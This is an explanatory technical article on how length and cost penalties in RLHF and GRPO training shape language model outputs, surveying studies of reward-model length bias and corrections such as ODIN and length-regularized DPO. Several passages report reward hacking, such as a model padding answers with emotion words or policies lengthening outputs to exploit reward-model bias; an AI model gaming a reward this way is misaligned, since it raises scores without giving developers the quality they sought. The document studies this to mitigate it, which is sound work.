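# How length and cost penalties in reward models affect language model outputs

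## What is a length or cost penalty, and where does it enter training?

A length penalty is a term in a language model's training reward that lowers the reward as the model's answer, or the reasoning it writes before the answer, gets longer. A cost penalty does the same for other uses of computation, such as elapsed time or tool calls (requests to a search engine, a code interpreter or some other program). Developers add these terms because generating each token (a word or piece of a word) takes time and money, and because the scores they train on are often higher for long answers regardless of quality, a tendency called length bias. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, lists length penalties among the common practices in training reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer.

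### Training a policy against a reward

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and therefore to every complete response. Researchers call a model viewed this way a policy. Reinforcement learning changes the policy by having the model write responses, scoring each one, and updating the model's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

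In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward comes from a second model, called the reward model. As Lambert describes it, developers start with a language model that can already follow instructions. They collect comparisons in which a person or another AI system picks the better of two responses to the same prompt, and they fit the reward model to those choices. Then they train the language model, called the policy, to raise the reward model's score. The fit usually uses the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that response A beats response B is exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))), where r is the score. Under this formula, A wins about 73% of the time if it scores 1 point higher than B, and about 52.5% of the time if it scores 0.1 points higher.

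When a program can check the answer, developers can use a verifiable reward instead of a reward model. In one of Lambert's examples, the model has to find the sum of all primes below 20, and a script extracts the final answer and gives a reward of 1 if it is 77. In another, the model has to write a function that returns Fibonacci numbers, and it gets a reward of 1 if the code passes its tests. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) points out that the two settings share a training objective and differ only in the source of the reward.

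Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a widely used way to turn scores into updates. The policy generates several responses to one prompt, and each response's "advantage" is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two of four responses are correct, the correct ones get +1 and the wrong ones get −1. The update raises the probability of every token in responses with positive advantages and lowers it in those with negative advantages. If every response in a group has the same score, the policy learns nothing from that group.

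All of these are outcome rewards, given once, at the end. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) contrasts them with step-level rewards, which are given after each reasoning step. A process reward model supplies such step-level scores. It commonly labels each step of a solution as correct, neutral or incorrect, though Lambert notes that a correct step need not lead towards the answer.

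Any such score only approximates what developers want, and a policy can raise the score without giving them more of it, which is called reward hacking. *AffectGPT-RL* (2026), a study of models that name emotions in their own words, gives a simple example. The scoring metric ignored synonyms, so extra emotion words weren't penalized and improved the odds of including the right one. The model began filling its answers with emotion words, and the remedy was a length penalty on the number of words listed. Hallucination is a different problem, in which the model presents a false or unsupported statement as fact. The two can overlap, for instance when a reward model gives high scores to false claims stated confidently.

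### The general form

A penalty comes in after the scoring and before the update:

trained reward = quality score − λ × cost

The quality score is either the reward model's output or the result of the check. The penalty weight λ is the amount of reward subtracted per unit of cost, and the developer chooses both λ and what counts as cost. *FrogNano* (2026), which trains a small coding agent, counts the tokens in the agent's reasoning, prose and tool calls, but not the text the tools return. *MAGE* (2026), which trains agents on games and other tasks, subtracts 0.5 for an invalid action. Its separate length penalty starts at half the maximum response length and rises to 1 at the maximum. A win earns 10 and a loss −10, so the largest length penalty is only a twentieth of the difference between winning and losing.

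Suppose GRPO samples four answers to a maths problem, with a penalty of λ = 0.001 per token. Two answers are correct, at 100 and 300 tokens, and two are wrong, at 200 tokens each. The rewards are then 0.9, 0.7, −0.2 and −0.2, and the advantages are about +1.19, +0.79, −0.99 and −0.99. Both correct answers still gain probability, but the shorter one gains more.

The signal is coarse, though, because every token in a response shares the same advantage. The update treats a useful sentence and the digression after it alike, and only comparison over many samples can separate them. *Length Value Model* (2026) argues that penalties applied at the end of generation have a related problem, because training has to carry the signal back through the whole sequence. It proposes a running estimate of the remaining length instead, so that each token gets its own feedback.

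### Limits, corrections and prompts

People also shorten outputs in ways that are easy to confuse with a penalty.

A hard token limit stops generation at a fixed count without penalizing length below it. Developers often set such limits to use their hardware efficiently. According to Lambert, a policy that keeps hitting the limit produces truncated answers unlike those the reward model was trained on, and the scores become unpredictable. His fix is to score only the responses that finish on their own and penalize the others for running over. *FrogNano* uses both a limit and a length penalty. A solved task earns the full reward of 1 if the agent stays within a token allowance. Beyond that, the reward falls in proportion to the logarithm of the overrun. An agent that solves the task but hits a hard limit on context, turns or time gets 0.5.

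Correcting the reward model is harder to distinguish from a penalty, because both can subtract a coefficient times length from the score. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard correction, in which the developer estimates how strongly the score depends on length across a fixed set of responses, then subtracts that part. A penalty's coefficient need not match that estimate. Suppose a reward model adds 0.0015 per token regardless of quality. A correction subtracts 0.0015 per token, so length no longer affects the score. A penalty of 0.001 per token on the uncorrected score would still leave the policy a gain of 0.0005 for each token of padding, while a penalty of 0.003 would make shorter responses score higher at equal quality. Judging the net pressure on length therefore requires knowing the bias in the original score as well as the penalty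 weight.

Asking for brevity in the prompt changes neither the reward nor the weights, and it works only as well as the model follows the instruction. Some models have a built-in version, such as the low, medium or high reasoning effort that OpenAI's gpt-oss takes from the system prompt (the standing instructions placed before a conversation). Lambert notes that developers may combine such prompts with length-controlled reinforcement learning.

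### What the penalty does to a response's probability

The standard RLHF objective also subtracts β times the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of a reference policy, often the model as it was before reinforcement learning. Developers add this term because a policy that only maximizes a learned score may exploit the reward model's errors, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains. A large β keeps the policy close to the reference. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes β as setting how heavily that movement is penalized, so it plays a role similar to λ's.

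With both terms in place, one can work out exactly which policy the objective favours. Fix a prompt. Write p₀(y) for the reference policy's probability of response y, p(y) for the trained policy's, and R(y) for the trained reward. The objective is the average of R under p, minus β times the KL divergence from p₀ to p. *EXACT* (2026) gives a short proof of the solution. Add the constraint that the probabilities sum to 1, and set the derivative with respect to p(y) to zero:

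R(y) − β × [log(p(y)/p₀(y)) + 1] + μ = 0

Here μ is a constant that enforces the constraint. Solving for p(y) gives

p(y) = p₀(y) × exp(R(y)/β) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. The objective is strictly concave, so there is no other maximum.

Now put the penalty in. With L(y) for length in tokens and Q(y) for the quality score, R(y) = Q(y) − λL(y). Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, derived the same expression on the way to a length-penalized method that learns from comparisons without a separate reward model. For two responses A and B, Z cancels:

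p(A)/p(B) = [p₀(A)/p₀(B)] × exp([Q(A) − Q(B)]/β) × exp(−λ[L(A) − L(B)]/β)

The last factor is the penalty's whole contribution. Each extra token multiplies a response's relative probability by exp(−λ/β).

If λ = 0.001 per token and β = 0.1, the penalty for one extra token multiplies a response's relative probability by exp(−0.01), or about 0.99. The penalty for a hundred extra tokens multiplies it by exp(−1), or about 0.37. To break even, those hundred tokens must raise the quality score by 0.1. On the Bradley–Terry scale, that is a small improvement, enough to shift an even split among judges to 52.5 to 47.5. If the tokens raise the score by 0.2 instead, the longer response is about 2.7 times as likely, relative to the shorter one, as it was under the reference policy.

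Published settings can be much harsher. Park and colleagues used 0.01 per token on a dialogue dataset, with β between 0.05 and 0.5. At β = 0.1, a hundred tokens that add nothing to the score multiply the relative probability by exp(−10), or about 0.00005. Lamparth and colleagues subtracted 4 or 8 points per hundred tokens with β at 0.02. Even the lower weight gives a factor of exp(−200), which is effectively zero. These weights can't be compared directly across experiments because reward models score on different scales. Lamparth and colleagues note that multiplying every reward by a number has the same effect as dividing β by it.

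The formula describes the optimum, which real training runs don't reach. GRPO and related algorithms optimize approximations of this objective, and Lambert reports that many recipes for reasoning models drop the KL term altogether. Without that term and its coefficient β, the optimal policy puts all its probability on the responses with the highest reward after the penalty, so a small difference in length can decide which of two equally good answers the model gives.

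The reference policy matters too, since the exponential can only reweight outputs that p₀ already makes possible. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) tested a length penalty on the task of multiplying a row of input values. The reward was 1 for a correct final token, minus a penalty proportional to length. The penalty produced an accurate and fast model when applied to a late pretraining checkpoint, which could already produce correct answers of medium length. The same penalty made training fail when applied to an earlier checkpoint.

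### The penalty as a price

Under the break-even condition, training makes a passage more likely if it raises the quality score by more than λ times its length, and less likely if it raises the score by less than that. The same test applies to padding and to a caveat the reader needs. The result depends on the passage's measured value, which may differ greatly from its real value.

A verifiable reward that checks only the final answer gives no credit for an explanation or a warning, and it rewards reasoning only to the extent that the reasoning makes a correct answer more likely. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and λ = 0.001 per token, any correct solution longer than 1,000 tokens scores below zero, so a wrong guess of a few tokens can score higher. Some designs for reasoning models avoid this by penalizing only correct answers, as *FrogNano* does. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length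 for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) also scales the penalty to the lengths of other correct answers to the same problem.

With a learned reward model, the errors can go either way. Here are four invented passages of 40 tokens each, at the same λ = 0.001 and β = 0.1, so that each has to add 0.04 to the score to break even:

| Passage | Added to the quality score | After the penalty | Change in relative probability |
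|---|---|---|---|
| Restates the question | 0.00 | −0.04 | × 0.67 |
| Needed caveat that the reward model undervalues | 0.03 | −0.01 | × 0.90 |
| Worked example that judges like | 0.10 | +0.06 | × 1.82 |
| Padding that the reward model overvalues | 0.05 | +0.01 | × 1.11 |

The model becomes less likely to include the caveat and more likely to include the overvalued padding. Raising λ to 0.0015 per token would increase the penalty on 40 tokens to 0.06, enough to make the padding's net reward negative, but it would also lower the caveat's multiplier further, from 0.90 to 0.74.

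## Why do trained models write long answers in the first place?

The padding in the table above is invented, but policies trained with RLHF do tend to write longer answers than they did before. One cause is length bias in the reward models. Another is how the training loss is calculated, which can make wrong answers longer even when the reward is verifiable.

### How much of the reward comes from length

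Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, asked how much of RLHF's improvement would remain if answers stayed the same length. They trained Llama-7B models with proximal policy optimization (PPO), an older algorithm related to GRPO that usually estimates advantages with a second network, the value network, instead of a group average. They used three datasets of comparisons. In WebGPT, people compared long answers to open questions. In Stack, the comparisons came from upvotes on StackExchange answers. In RLCD, a language model wrote both replies in a dialogue, prompted once for a better reply and once for a worse one.

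Answers got longer in all three settings. To separate the effect of length from other changes, Singhal and colleagues grouped outputs by length into 20-token bins and, within each bin, compared the reward model's scores for outputs from before and after training.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average tokens, before → after RLHF | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Share of the reward gain left at equal length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
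| Win rate over the starting model, learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate over the starting model, length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Average tokens, length-only reward | 118 | 252 | 98 |

On WebGPT, nearly all of the gain in reward came from longer answers. The remaining 2% is unreliable, because few answers from before and after training fell into the same length bins. So Singhal and colleagues repeated the comparison with a stronger KL term, which kept the lengths closer together, and that share rose to 15%. Stack may look better partly because its answers were already near the length limit.

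The length-only run in the table replaced the reward model with a formula, 1 − |length/target − 1|, which takes no account of content and is highest when an answer hits a target length. This run did about as well as the one with the learned reward. Singhal and colleagues warn that the judges, 12 simulated annotators built on OpenAI models, may themselves favour length, but that can't be the whole explanation. On WebGPT, the longest of eight answers from the starting model averaged 141 tokens and won only 48% of comparisons, while the length-trained policy's answers averaged 118 tokens and won 56%. Dropping the KL term also produced longer answers that won less often on WebGPT and RLCD. Singhal and colleagues guess that the KL term ruled out repetition and similar filler, so the policy had to reach the target by being more descriptive. On this evidence, a policy that beats its starting model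 may have learned little from the reward model that it couldn't have learned from a length-only reward.

The reward models' scores tracked length much more closely than the preference labels did. Always picking the longer answer would have matched the labels 56% of the time on WebGPT, 60% on Stack and 63% on RLCD. Yet among eight answers to the same prompt, the correlation between length and the reward model's score was 0.72, 0.55 and 0.67 respectively. Singhal and colleagues traced this to how the reward models learned. Most comparisons were hard, and the models gave both answers similar scores. In the comparisons they scored confidently, the labels mostly favoured the longer answer. When they were confident but wrong, the labels usually favoured the shorter one.

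Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Loose lips sink ships*, found the same pattern in a reward model trained on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. When they scored 4,000 outputs from a model that had not yet gone through reinforcement learning, the scores rose with length. They treat length as a confounder because annotators tend to prefer longer text, so a reward model can predict their choices from length without learning what they wanted. Accuracy on held-out comparisons won't reveal the problem, because those comparisons have the same bias. The problem appears once the policy writes answers unlike those in the dataset. To correct the reward model, they train a small second model to absorb the length signal, then discard that model.

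### What happened when researchers pushed back

Singhal and colleagues also tried to stop the growth. One of their methods was a length penalty that added (1 − length/N) × σ to the reward, where N is a maximum length and σ is a running standard deviation of the reward model's scores. In the notation used earlier, the penalty weight is λ = σ/N per token, plus a constant.

The penalty worked only on RLCD. On WebGPT and Stack, the reward failed to rise during training, and stricter versions of the penalty made this worse. On RLCD, answers averaged 59 tokens before training, 94 after standard PPO, and 72 with the penalty, so the penalty removed 22 of the 35 tokens that training had added. It also lost some of the improvement from training. The judges preferred the penalized policy's answers to standard PPO's in 44% of comparisons, and the starting model's answers to standard PPO's in 37%.

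Shortening answers lowered the win rate less on WebGPT. When Singhal and colleagues standardized the reward scores with running averages, answers averaged 128 tokens instead of 230 and won 49% of the time against standard PPO. Dropping overlong answers from the updates gave 127 tokens and a 48% win rate. Neither win rate differed significantly from 50%, which suggests that the last hundred tokens of a standard PPO answer on WebGPT added very little, at least for these judges. A stronger KL term gave 120 tokens but did measurably worse, at 45%. None of these changes to PPO brought answers back to their length before PPO.

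They got their best result by changing the data. For each difference in length, they discarded comparisons until the longer and shorter answers won equally often, then trained a new reward model. On Stack, the resulting policy averaged 148 tokens, compared with the starting model's 203, and beat standard PPO in 57% of comparisons. This is good evidence that a reward model can learn something other than length. But on WebGPT, the balanced reward model predicted preferences barely better than chance. On RLCD, it stayed strongly correlated with length, and the policy trained on it won 44% of comparisons against standard PPO, the same as with the penalty.

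Another change to the data was to pair rejected answers with answers to unrelated prompts and label the on-topic answer as better. This weakened the correlation between reward and length without reducing the reward model's accuracy. The policies trained this way won 58% of comparisons against standard PPO on Stack, 49% on WebGPT and 44% on RLCD, and none of the study's other interventions worked in every setting either.

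### How the loss treats a long wrong answer

Answers also grow under verifiable rewards, which the explanations above don't account for. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, trained on such rewards, wrote longer responses as training went on, and many researchers took this as a sign that it was learning to reason more carefully. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that part of the growth came from a division in GRPO's loss.

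The standard loss averages over the tokens in each response before it averages over the responses, so each token's share is the response's advantage divided by its length. Suppose half the answers in a group are correct, with advantages of +1 and −1 as before:

| Answer | Tokens | Advantage | Weight on each token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, short | 100 | +1 | +0.010 |
| Correct, long | 1,000 | +1 | +0.001 |
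| Wrong, short | 100 | −1 | −0.010 |
| Wrong, long | 1,000 | −1 | −0.001 |

When training divides each token's weight by the length of the answer, the update pushes ten times as hard against each token of a 100-token wrong answer as against each token of an equally wrong 1,000-token one. The longer answer's extra tokens don't make up for this. A response's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so dividing every token's weight by 1,000 divides the whole response's advantage by 1,000. Over many updates, short wrong answers become less likely faster than long ones. Among correct answers, short ones gain the most.

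PPO's published formula contains no such division, but Liu and colleagues found it in all five open-source implementations of PPO for language models that they examined. They suspect that programmers carried the habit over from pretraining, where every sequence fills a context of the same length, so the division doesn't change the relative weight of each sequence.

Their alternative, Dr. GRPO, divides by a constant. They compared it with GRPO by training a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on competition maths problems with a verifiable reward. Under both methods, responses lengthened as the reward rose. After the reward began to level off, responses kept lengthening under GRPO but largely stopped under Dr. GRPO. Dr. GRPO also made wrong answers on the test benchmarks substantially shorter without losing accuracy. But it drops the division by the group's standard deviation too, so the comparison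 doesn't isolate the effect of length.

Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025), in *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, reach a similar conclusion for PPO with a different argument. In their setup, the reward arrives at the last token, and PPO passes it back through the response, multiplying it by 0.95 at each step. If the reward for a wrong answer is −0.5, the last token gets −0.5, the one before it −0.475, and so on. Ignoring errors in the value network, these add up to about −0.5/(1 − 0.95) = −10 for any long response. The loss is the negative of the average, so it is about 0.01 for a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens and 0.001 for one of 10,000. For correct answers the signs flip, so shorter responses get the lower loss.

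To test whether minimizing the loss makes responses longer, Fatemi and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on four olympiad problems that it never solved, so every response earned a reward of −0.5. The loss fell as the responses grew. They call this direct evidence that it does, but the evidence is weaker than that, because their formula gives longer wrong answers a smaller loss whatever made them longer.

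They also dispute Liu and colleagues' explanation of GRPO. They say that looking at the divisor alone is misleading, because the sum over a response's tokens also grows as the response gets longer. Their own explanation is based on the token that ends the response. When the answer is wrong, the update makes that token less likely at that point, so the model becomes more likely to continue, and when the answer is right, the update makes stopping there more likely. Both accounts predict longer wrong answers, but they differ on the remedy, because a constant divisor would not remove the update against the ending token of a wrong answer.

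### How large is the loss effect?

The effect on length is probably modest in ordinary GRPO. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that positive and negative contributions roughly balance within each GRPO update, which limits the effect. It finds a larger effect in GSPO, a variant that works with the probabilities of whole responses. In *R²PO* (2026), wrong answers to grade-school maths problems grew from 281 to 295 tokens between an early checkpoint and the end of GRPO training, while correct ones stayed at 212. The growth is in the predicted direction, but it is a 5% change on 100 problems, only some of which the model got wrong.

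The direction also depends on how often the policy succeeds. The division favours long answers when most answers are wrong and short ones when most are right. *Falcon Perception-HD* (2026) reports the second case in a vision model trained to list the objects in crowded scenes. Early in training, short outputs were more likely to earn a positive advantage, and the division strengthened the push towards them, so the model learned to list fewer objects.

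Many developers have dropped the division by response length. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, lists seven methods besides Dr. GRPO that omit it. Another option is to average over all the tokens in the group. *Learning When to Think* (2026) does this when training a model to choose between brief and long reasoning. The standard loss would give the weakest updates to the long mode, which handles the hardest problems.

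Averaging over all tokens has its own side effect, as *Balanced Aggregation* (2026) points out. If there are two correct answers of 100 tokens each and two wrong ones of 400 each, the wrong answers get 80% of the weight in the update. Averaging each response separately would give correct and wrong answers equal weight. Changing the averaging rule may therefore change answer lengths even if the penalty stays the same, which makes it hard to compare penalty weights across training recipes.

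### Reward models have partly reversed

The early findings on reward models need updating, because developers have since curated their training data to remove the preference for length. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested an older reward model, OpenAssistant's DeBERTa, against four newer ones. For each grade-school maths problem, they used a wrong solution of about 184 words, a correct one of about 171 words, and a version of the correct one padded to about 477 words. They counted how often each reward model scored the short and padded correct solutions above the wrong one. A model with no length bias would do equally well with both.

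| Reward model | Concise correct beats wrong | Verbose correct beats wrong | Length–score correlation within a chat prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | +0.168 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | +0.088 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | +0.065 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | +0.134 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | −0.061 |

DeBERTa chose the correct answer no more often than chance until that answer was made longer. All four newer models did worse when the correct answer was longer, and AllenAI's model dropped by 25 points. Fein and colleagues interpret this as overcorrection, with the newer models sometimes choosing a concise wrong answer over a long correct one. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model wrote the longer versions, so some of the lower scores may reflect clumsy rewriting as well as length.

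Newer reward models do not always favour short answers. The last column of the table reports a separate test, in which the reward models scored 64 answers to each of 512 chat prompts. Three of the four newer models still had a slight tendency to score longer answers higher. Across RewardBench2, a broad benchmark for reward models, length and score were positively correlated for all five models, from 0.27 for Skywork-Llama-8B to 0.61 for DeBERTa. These correlations overstate any bias towards length because they pool different prompts, some of which call for longer answers. When the maths answers were ordinary samples instead of padded rewrites, the four newer models' scores had almost no correlation with length. These models seem to penalise verbosity mainly when an answer is much longer than it needs to be.

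### When the extra length is worth having

A positive correlation between length and score isn't a fault in itself. Singhal and colleagues allow that a longer answer may be more informative, and Fein and colleagues ask only that length alone not change the score when answers are equally correct. That standard works for arithmetic, where one can pad a solution without changing its answer, but it is much harder to apply to advice or explanation, where extra sentences usually change the content too.

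The best sign that length helps reasoning is that responses still grew along with the reward under Dr. GRPO, after Liu and colleagues removed the division by response length. But long reasoning often accompanies failure. On a set of 500 competition maths problems, Fatemi and colleagues found that correct responses from a small DeepSeek reasoning model averaged 3,518 tokens and wrong ones 11,519. They see a link between concision and accuracy. That link may be real, but hard problems also lead to both longer responses and more mistakes. We can't tell from the averages whether stopping a particular 11,000-token attempt early would have led to a correct answer or removed its only chance of reaching one.

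A developer who adds a penalty therefore needs to know where the length comes from. If the loss is lengthening wrong answers, changing how it is averaged may fix this without harming useful reasoning. If the reward model has a real bias toward long answers, as DeBERTa does, a penalty offsets it. But AllenAI's reward model already scores a verbose correct solution below a wrong one about 44% of the time, and a penalty would make that mistake more common.

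## Does penalizing length make chat answers better or worse?

In most of the experiments below, penalizing length or correcting for it made chat answers shorter without lowering their ratings, and some methods also raised the ratings. The strength of this evidence depends on the judges, who tend to favour long answers.

People have a moderate preference for longer answers. Chen, Zhu and colleagues report in *ODIN* (2024) that the preferred answer is the longer one in 66% of pairs in test data from OpenAssistant, a public collection of conversations that people wrote and ranked. In Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, preferred replies average 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7, according to Park and colleagues. AI judges' preferences can follow length much more closely. Park and colleagues cite an earlier study in which GPT-4 compared 13-billion-parameter models with an older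 OpenAI model, and the win rates had a correlation of 0.96 with the average number of distinct tokens in the answers.

If judges reward length for its own sake, a raw win rate will make a penalized model look worse than it is.

### Comparing answers at equal length

AlpacaEval is a benchmark of 805 instructions. A GPT-4 Turbo judge compares a model's answer to each one with the answer of a fixed baseline, also GPT-4 Turbo, and the win rate is the average probability that the judge prefers the model's answer. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) told the baseline model to answer in as much detail as possible, and its win rate against its own ordinary answers rose from 50% to 64.3%. When they told it to be concise instead, the win rate fell to 22.9%.

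Their remedy is to estimate what the win rate would have been if both answers had been the same length. They fit a logistic regression to the judge's preferences:

P(win) = logistic(M + φ × tanh(ΔL/s) + D)

M is the difference in overall strength between the two models, and D adjusts for how hard the instruction is. ΔL is the difference in length between the two answers, s is the standard deviation of that difference, and φ measures how strongly length affects the judge's preference. The tanh function flattens out, so extra length has less effect as the difference grows. After fitting the regression, Dubois and colleagues set the length term to zero and average the predictions.

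If M and D are both zero and φ is 1, an answer one standard deviation longer than the baseline's wins 68% of the time, and an answer three standard deviations longer wins 73%. The length-controlled win rate is 50% in both cases.

With this correction, the baseline model's score varied only from 41.9% to 51.6% across the same prompts. The ranking of models also agreed better with Chatbot Arena, where users vote between the answers of two anonymous models. The rank correlation rose from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models. Dubois and colleagues call the increase significant, but their test gives p = 0.07, so it could be due to chance. The Arena votes also have some length bias. Better agreement with them suggests that the AI judge overvalued length compared with people, but it doesn't show whether people overvalue length too.

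The correction can also score very short answers too highly. Dubois and colleagues cut most of GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The raw win rate was 3.7%. A simple version of the length correction raised it to 25.9%, and the published version, which limits how much the regression can attribute to length, still gave 12.2%. Anyone using the metric to assess a penalized model should therefore check that its answers haven't become extremely short.

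In the same study, telling models to be concise lowered the length-controlled win rate of all six tested. Claude 2.1's fell from 25.3% to 18.2%, for example. Either the correction for length was incomplete or the shorter answers left out something useful.

### Removing length from the reward model

Chen and colleagues object to a fixed penalty per token because the relation between score and length can shift during reinforcement learning as the policy's answers change. They prefer to remove the effect of length from the reward model before training the policy.

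Their method, ODIN, gives one reward model two output layers, or heads. One produces a quality score r_Q and the other a length score r_L. The sum of the two has to predict which answer people preferred, and additional terms in the loss push the effect of length into r_L:

loss = ranking loss(r_Q + r_L) + |corr(r_Q, L)| − corr(r_L, L) + |W_Q · W_L|

The ranking loss is the standard Bradley–Terry loss. The next two terms push the quality score's correlation with length towards 0 and the length score's towards 1. The last term makes the two heads' weights, W_Q and W_L, orthogonal so that the heads draw on different features of the text. Chen and colleagues then discard the length head and train the policy on r_Q alone.

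They trained the reward model from Vicuna-7B, an open chat model, on 22,065 OpenAssistant comparisons:

| | Ordinary reward model | ODIN's quality head |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between score and length | 0.451 | −0.03 |
| Accuracy on all test pairs | 70.1% | 69.2% |
| Accuracy when people preferred the longer answer | 86.8% | 82.4% |
| Accuracy when people preferred the shorter answer | 39.3% | 45.4% |

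The correlation with length almost disappears, and accuracy falls by about one point. But when people preferred the shorter answer, the quality head still scores the longer one higher more than half the time. This may be partly because the loss measures correlation across a batch of different prompts. Even when that correlation is zero, length can still affect the choice between two answers to the same prompt.

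Chen and colleagues then trained policies with PPO and with ReMax, a simpler algorithm that needs no value network. To keep GPT-4's length bias from determining the outcome, they compared the best ratings it gave each method at each average length. At the same length, subtracting a constant amount per token led to higher ratings than using the uncorrected reward model, and ODIN led to higher ratings than the penalty. In a broader comparison, the baselines could combine the penalty with limits on extreme rewards, and Chen and colleagues searched more settings for them than for ODIN. ODIN still did better when answers averaged at least 210 tokens.

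Vicuna's answers averaged 220 tokens before this training. The experiment therefore shows that a policy can improve without its answers getting much longer, but not that it can still improve if they get much shorter.

Chen and colleagues also asked eight college students to compare answers from ODIN policies with answers of similar length from policies trained with the plain penalty. Each comparison covered 60 prompts, with at least three ratings per prompt. The students preferred ODIN's answers at every length tested, most clearly at the longest, 260 tokens. The rating guidelines asked for brevity and discouraged repetition. Because the average lengths were matched, neither policy had much advantage from being shorter, but the guidelines could still favour the one that used less filler.

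A constant length penalty can leave filler in an answer, as an example in *ODIN* shows. Asked to prove that 3 + 5 = 9, the ODIN policy corrected the sum in 18 tokens. The policy trained with PPO and a length penalty took 69 tokens, repeating the correction and then offering further help. This is a hand-picked example, so it doesn't show how common the difference is.

On four benchmarks of reasoning, knowledge and truthfulness, ODIN policies led ordinary ones by up to one point on TruthfulQA. The differences on the other three were too small to matter much. "ODIN: Disentangled Reward Mitigates Hacking in RLHF" claims that ODIN policies do better at every length on all four, but at 260 tokens the ordinary policy scored slightly higher on BBH and MMLU.

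### A length term in direct preference optimization

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy on comparisons directly, with no separate reward model. For a preferred answer A and a rejected answer B, training raises A's probability relative to B's, measured against the reference policy. Park and colleagues add a length term to the loss:

loss = −log σ(β log[p(A)/p₀(A)] − β log[p(B)/p₀(B)] + λ[L(A) − L(B)])

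Here σ is the logistic function, and the other symbols are defined as before. The length term changes each pair's gradient weight. At the start of training, p equals p₀, so ordinary DPO gives every pair a weight of 0.5. With λ = 0.01, a pair gets a weight of σ(−1), or about 0.27, if the preferred answer is 100 tokens longer, and σ(1), or about 0.73, if it is 100 tokens shorter. The policy therefore learns more from pairs in which people preferred the shorter answer.

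Park and colleagues tested this on Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, with Anthropic's dialogue comparisons and a set of Reddit summaries. Ordinary DPO produced answers about twice as long as those in the training data, even though people had only slightly preferred longer answers in that data. The length term kept answers much closer to their length before DPO. GPT-4 compared 256 answers from each trained model with the answers people had preferred in the dataset. The length term slightly raised the win rate on dialogue and slightly lowered it on summaries, but neither change was statistically significant. GPT-4 tends to favour longer answers, so similar win rates with much shorter answers are a good result for the penalty.

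The headline figure from Park and colleagues' study, an improvement of up to 20% in win rate, comes from a different comparison, between penalized policies and unpenalized ones that wrote answers of the same average length. The unpenalized policies matched that length because a high β had kept them close to the reference policy. At equal length, the penalized policies won almost 20% more often on dialogue and almost 15% more often on summaries. This is evidence that a length term is a better way to control length than a strong KL term, not that adding the term to an otherwise identical training run improves answers by 20%.

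### Estimating the bias from the scores

A developer who already has a reward model can correct its scores without retraining it. Huang and colleagues proposed such a method in 2024, called post-hoc calibration. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, describe the procedure. For each answer, it fits a straight line to the scores of other answers of similar length and takes the fitted value as the part of the score due to length. Subtracting that part gives

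corrected score = r(y) − f(L(y))

where f is the local estimate. DatologyAI (2026), in *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency*, reports that the correction raised average scores on RewardBench, a benchmark of reward models, by 3.11 points across 33 models. That is a gain in choosing between existing answers. A policy trained on the corrected score might still find another bias to exploit, the problem that Lamparth and colleagues call reward bias substitution.

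Zhao and colleagues argue that the usual assumption of a linear bias is wrong. Their method, FiMi-RM, starts from an ordinary reward model and trains a small network to predict its score from length alone. It then continues training the reward model with the loss

loss = ranking loss + |corr(r, r̂)|

where r̂ is the small network's prediction. The two models take turns, switching every eight steps, so the estimate of the bias keeps up as the reward model changes. The fitted curves rose almost linearly for short answers and flattened for longer ones, and in some cases they dipped slightly for very long answers.

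If that shape is typical, a constant penalty per token is too small for short answers and too large for long ones. Suppose the bias adds 0.002 to the reward per token up to 200 tokens and nothing after that. With a penalty of 0.001 per token, padding a short answer still raises its reward by 0.001 per token. A 500-token answer loses 0.3 relative to a 200-token one, even though the bias added nothing for the extra 300 tokens.

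Zhao and colleagues trained their reward models from Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma2-9B on Anthropic's comparisons. FiMi-RM became less accurate on pairs where people preferred the longer answer and more accurate where they preferred the shorter one, and its overall accuracy fell slightly. Zhao and colleagues report less verbose answers and higher length-controlled win rates when they used the reward model to pick the best of eight answers or to label data for DPO. They did not test it with PPO, which they considered too resource-intensive and too sensitive to its settings. Online reinforcement learning methods like PPO are a harder test, because training can push the policy toward answers that the corrected reward model still overrates.

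They don't regard the lower accuracy on pairs where the longer answer is preferred as a real loss. A model that always chose the longer answer would get every one of those pairs right without understanding any of them, so losing that shortcut should lower accuracy there. That is a fair argument, but removing a real sign of quality would also lower accuracy. If the longer answers in a dataset are better on average because they cover more of the question, a fit of score against length will include that benefit in the estimated bias. ODIN's correlation terms and post-hoc calibration both have this problem, since both are designed to remove any link between score and length.

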